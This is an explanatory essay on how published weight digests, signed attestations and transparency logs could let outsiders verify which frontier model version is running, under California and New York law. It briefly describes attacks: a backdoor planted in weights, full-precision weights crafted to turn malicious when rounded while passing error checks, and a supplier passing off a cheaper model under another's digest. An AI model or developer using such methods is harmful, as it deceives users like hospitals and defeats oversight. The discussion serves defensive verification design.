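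To show that a developer failed to report a change, an outsider has to establish that the model changed and that the change met the developer's own criterion for reporting. Digests can prove that downloaded weights changed, and repeated tests can suggest that a hosted model did. Whether the change met the criterion may depend on internal test results. A public digest for every version would let outsiders prove changes to downloadable models and give investigators a list of versions to ask about.

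Under *SB 53* (2025), California plans to review its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year from 2027. The reviewers must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model or company is covered. This requirement does not apply to the term "substantially modified", which is not among the definitions under review.

Companies that host a model may also fall outside these laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a company that only hosts or deploys other developers' models is not a frontier developer under the RAISE Act. If it served such a model at lower precision without saying so, as some services appear to have done with Meta's Llama models, it would have no duty to report the change.

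Both laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but an unauthorised change to a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury or leads to another kind of incident on the list. If an intruder planted a backdoor in a frontier model and the developer found and removed it, the altered weights alone would not require a report. The report forms cover the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description, but not the version of the model involved.

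From 2027, New York can fine a large developer that fails to publish a required report up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, so the hospital could not. The new state office that will administer the act may also consider further publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. That power looks broad enough for the office to propose that developers publish digests, without a new statute.

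### A draft standard for signing every stage

Lawmakers who wanted to require digests would need a format to refer to. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes one that runs from the training data to each answer. At every stage, the publisher signs a record that is meant to include the digest of the previous one:

| Stage | What the publisher signs |
|---|---|
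| Training data | A Merkle root over the documents, with claims about licences and screening for poisoned data |
| Weights | Their digest, or a Merkle root over the layers, with the model's name and version |
| Rounding to lower precision, if any | The digest of the rounded file, the error in each layer, and the digest of the program used |
| Deployment | The digest of the deployed weights, a public key for checking answers, and a hardware attestation |
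| Each answer | Digests of the request and the answer, the digest of the weights, the time, and a number used only once |

A hospital could check the signature on a report and then follow the records back to the training data. The signature would also prevent the supplier from denying that it sent that report in response to that request.

The signature alone does not prove Sharif's claim that the framework binds each answer to the version that produced it. The supplier could run a cheaper model, attach the expensive model's digest to its answer, and sign both with the same key. The hardware attestation could prevent this only if it covered the weights and the signing key never left the protected hardware.

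The check on rounded models has a similar weakness. Verifiers are supposed to reject a file if the rounding errors in its layers are unusually large, which would catch crude changes to the weights during conversion. But an attacker can prepare full-precision weights that behave well until ordinary rounding turns them into a malicious model, and the rounding errors would then look normal.

Old answers may become hard to check. Sharif recommends replacing each answer-signing key at least once a month and removing it from the publisher's website 30 days later. A supplier that replaces its keys every 30 days would therefore remove each one from its website within 60 days of its first use. A hospital disputing a March report in June would need to have saved the deployment record, which contains the key, or to ask the supplier for an archived copy.

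The proposal takes its Merkle tree for training data from Certificate Transparency but has no public log. A publisher could therefore equivocate, for instance by preparing two accounts of the training data for the same weights and showing whichever was more convenient.

The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is a first version by a single author at the London company CyberSecAI, dated 31 March 2026 and set to expire on 2 October. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and submission does not mean the IETF endorses it. A law or contract that cited this draft would be relying on an unfinished proposal.

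### Public receipts and version histories

The IETF's Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) working group has designed an architecture that could supply the missing log. A publisher signs a statement about a product, such as "this is the digest of version 3", and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration rules, adds it to an append-only record, and returns a receipt proving that the statement is in the record. The publisher can pass the statement and receipt to customers, who can check both offline.

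The service can register a statement without receiving the product, so a publisher could log a model's digest while keeping the weights secret. Like any other log, it still needs witnesses to guard against split views.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is best known for signed labels that record how someone made or edited an image. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the same labels to models to record how versions depend on each other. A fine-tuned model's label lists the base model and the new training data as "ingredients", and each intermediate checkpoint's label lists the previous checkpoint. The digests in these labels let users trace several later releases back to a shared checkpoint, while the EU form identifies base models only by name and version.

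C2PA lets publishers record only the final model if they have no intermediate checkpoints or will not release versions from them. It has no guidance yet on combinations of several models. One of its sample records names the outdated hash function SHA-1, which publishers should replace with SHA-256.

### Digests recorded by AI chips

Governments may one day need to verify each other's AI development without trusting each other's records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses placing a tamper-resistant processor next to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, which inspectors would compare with the work the country had declared.

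A chip that logged a 32-byte digest of the weights every hour would produce only about 280 kilobytes a year. An inspector could pick an entry and ask the inspected country for the matching weights. A country that had secretly trained a different model could not produce weights from a permitted model with the same digest.

The country would have to keep the exact bytes, because repeating the training might give slightly different numbers. A full snapshot of 10,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each would take up 800 terabytes, so inspectors would probably have to sample only a few chips at unpredictable times. They would also need to know which part of the model each chip held. A match would show only that the weights had been in the chip's memory. To check that they came from the declared training run, inspectors would have to repeat some of the work in a data centre that both countries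 trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

They also consider how one country could test another's model and be sure it was testing the right one. Protected hardware could show that the code and weights in use are the ones that were tested. They expect simple versions soon, but warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that developers could probably design and test one version of the added processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The estimate does not cover when countries would install the processors. They thought most of the mechanisms in their report needed years of research before they could be used, and suggested that physical inspections could often substitute for the missing technology.

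### The case for and against mandatory digests

A legal duty to publish digests would add very little work for developers, since hashing even a very large model takes about half an hour. California already requires a report for each major release, and New York will require one from 2027. Developers could add the version number and the new and previous digests to these reports.

New York's legislature found in *S. 8828* that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. It therefore called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". A digest would meet all three criteria if the law specified how to compute it, but the legislature did not ask for one.

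Digests would be most valuable after an incident. If a frontier model caused serious harm, investigators would need to know which version was running and whether the developer had since replaced it. The developer might have a reason to hand over different weights, and investigators could detect this by checking them against a digest published beforehand. For a hosted model, they would still need evidence that the service was using the weights that match the digest at the time.

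Anthropic supports publishing a system card at deployment and updating it after substantial modifications, but opposes trying to "lock in specific technical approaches that may not make sense over time". Although Anthropic was not discussing digests, the history of hash functions gives its concern some support, because a law passed in 1991 might have prescribed MD4, which has since been broken. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by requiring a collision-resistant digest and letting a standards body choose the function and update that choice.

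A compulsory digest could also give users a false sense of safety. A hospital might assume that somebody had approved a model because it appeared in a government register, but a model with a backdoor could have an equally valid entry. The register would need a clear notice that nobody had tested the model, and some users would still misread it.

If developers had to write a safety report every time a model's digest changed, they might delay small repairs or fill the reports with standard text. The law could instead require an automatic log entry for every version and a written report only for substantial modifications. The log would be too long for most users to follow, but an auditor could use it to find a series of small changes that added up to a large one.

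Developers may also fear that new entries will reveal their release plans. Publishing each digest on the day of release would protect the schedule but leave no earlier record. To commit earlier, a developer could publish one Merkle root every Friday over a fixed number of randomised commitments, whether or not it had a new model. Outsiders could not tell which commitments corresponded to real models. However, the developer could again commit to twenty variants and later reveal only the best one, unless it also had to open all the commitments confidentially to a regulator.
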